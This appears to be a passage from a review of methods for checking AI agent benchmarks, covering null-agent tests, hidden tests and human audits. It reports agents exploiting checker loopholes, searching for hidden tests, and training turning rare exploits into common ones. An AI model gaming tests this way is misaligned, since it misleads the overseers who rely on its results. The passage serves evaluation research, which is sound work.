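Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to repair the checker in CVE-Bench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, which reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. One of the simplest ways to test a checker is to run an agent that does nothing. On *MultiVerse* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, such an agent passed none of 397 tasks. This rules out the crudest loopholes, but an agent that is trying to pass might still find others, as one did on 22% of the command-line tasks.

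Running the agent on held-out tasks and recording the checker's verdicts is enough to catch an estimation error. AgentPRM's procedure ends by returning the policy that did best on validation tasks, which would keep the version with 82% success and discard the one with 70%. The drawback is that measuring success requires playing full episodes, and Choudhury was looking for a warning sign that doesn't require them.

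Detecting a specification error requires a different check, such as hidden tests, because the exploit also works on new tasks with the same checker. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings that the official tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, accepted wrong repairs, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, though none of the 17 experiments tried this. The tests must also be out of the agent's reach, since some agents in Gui's study searched for them. If developers repeatedly use the same hidden tests to choose between agents, they will gradually select for agents that exploit the gaps in those tests. A correct result also doesn't show how the agent got it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) points out that a benchmark can verify an outcome without establishing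 that the agent based it on information it had found. WikiHow's question-answering tasks have this weakness.

**Human audits.** A person can compare the result with the request and notice exploits that no test anticipated, as Zhou and colleagues did in Guess My City. But audits cover few episodes. If an agent exploits a loophole in 1% of its episodes, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time. Sampling only the episodes with the highest rewards makes detection more likely, because successful exploits earn high rewards. Training can also turn a rare exploit into a common one within a few hundred steps, so an audit of an early version is weak evidence about the final agent.
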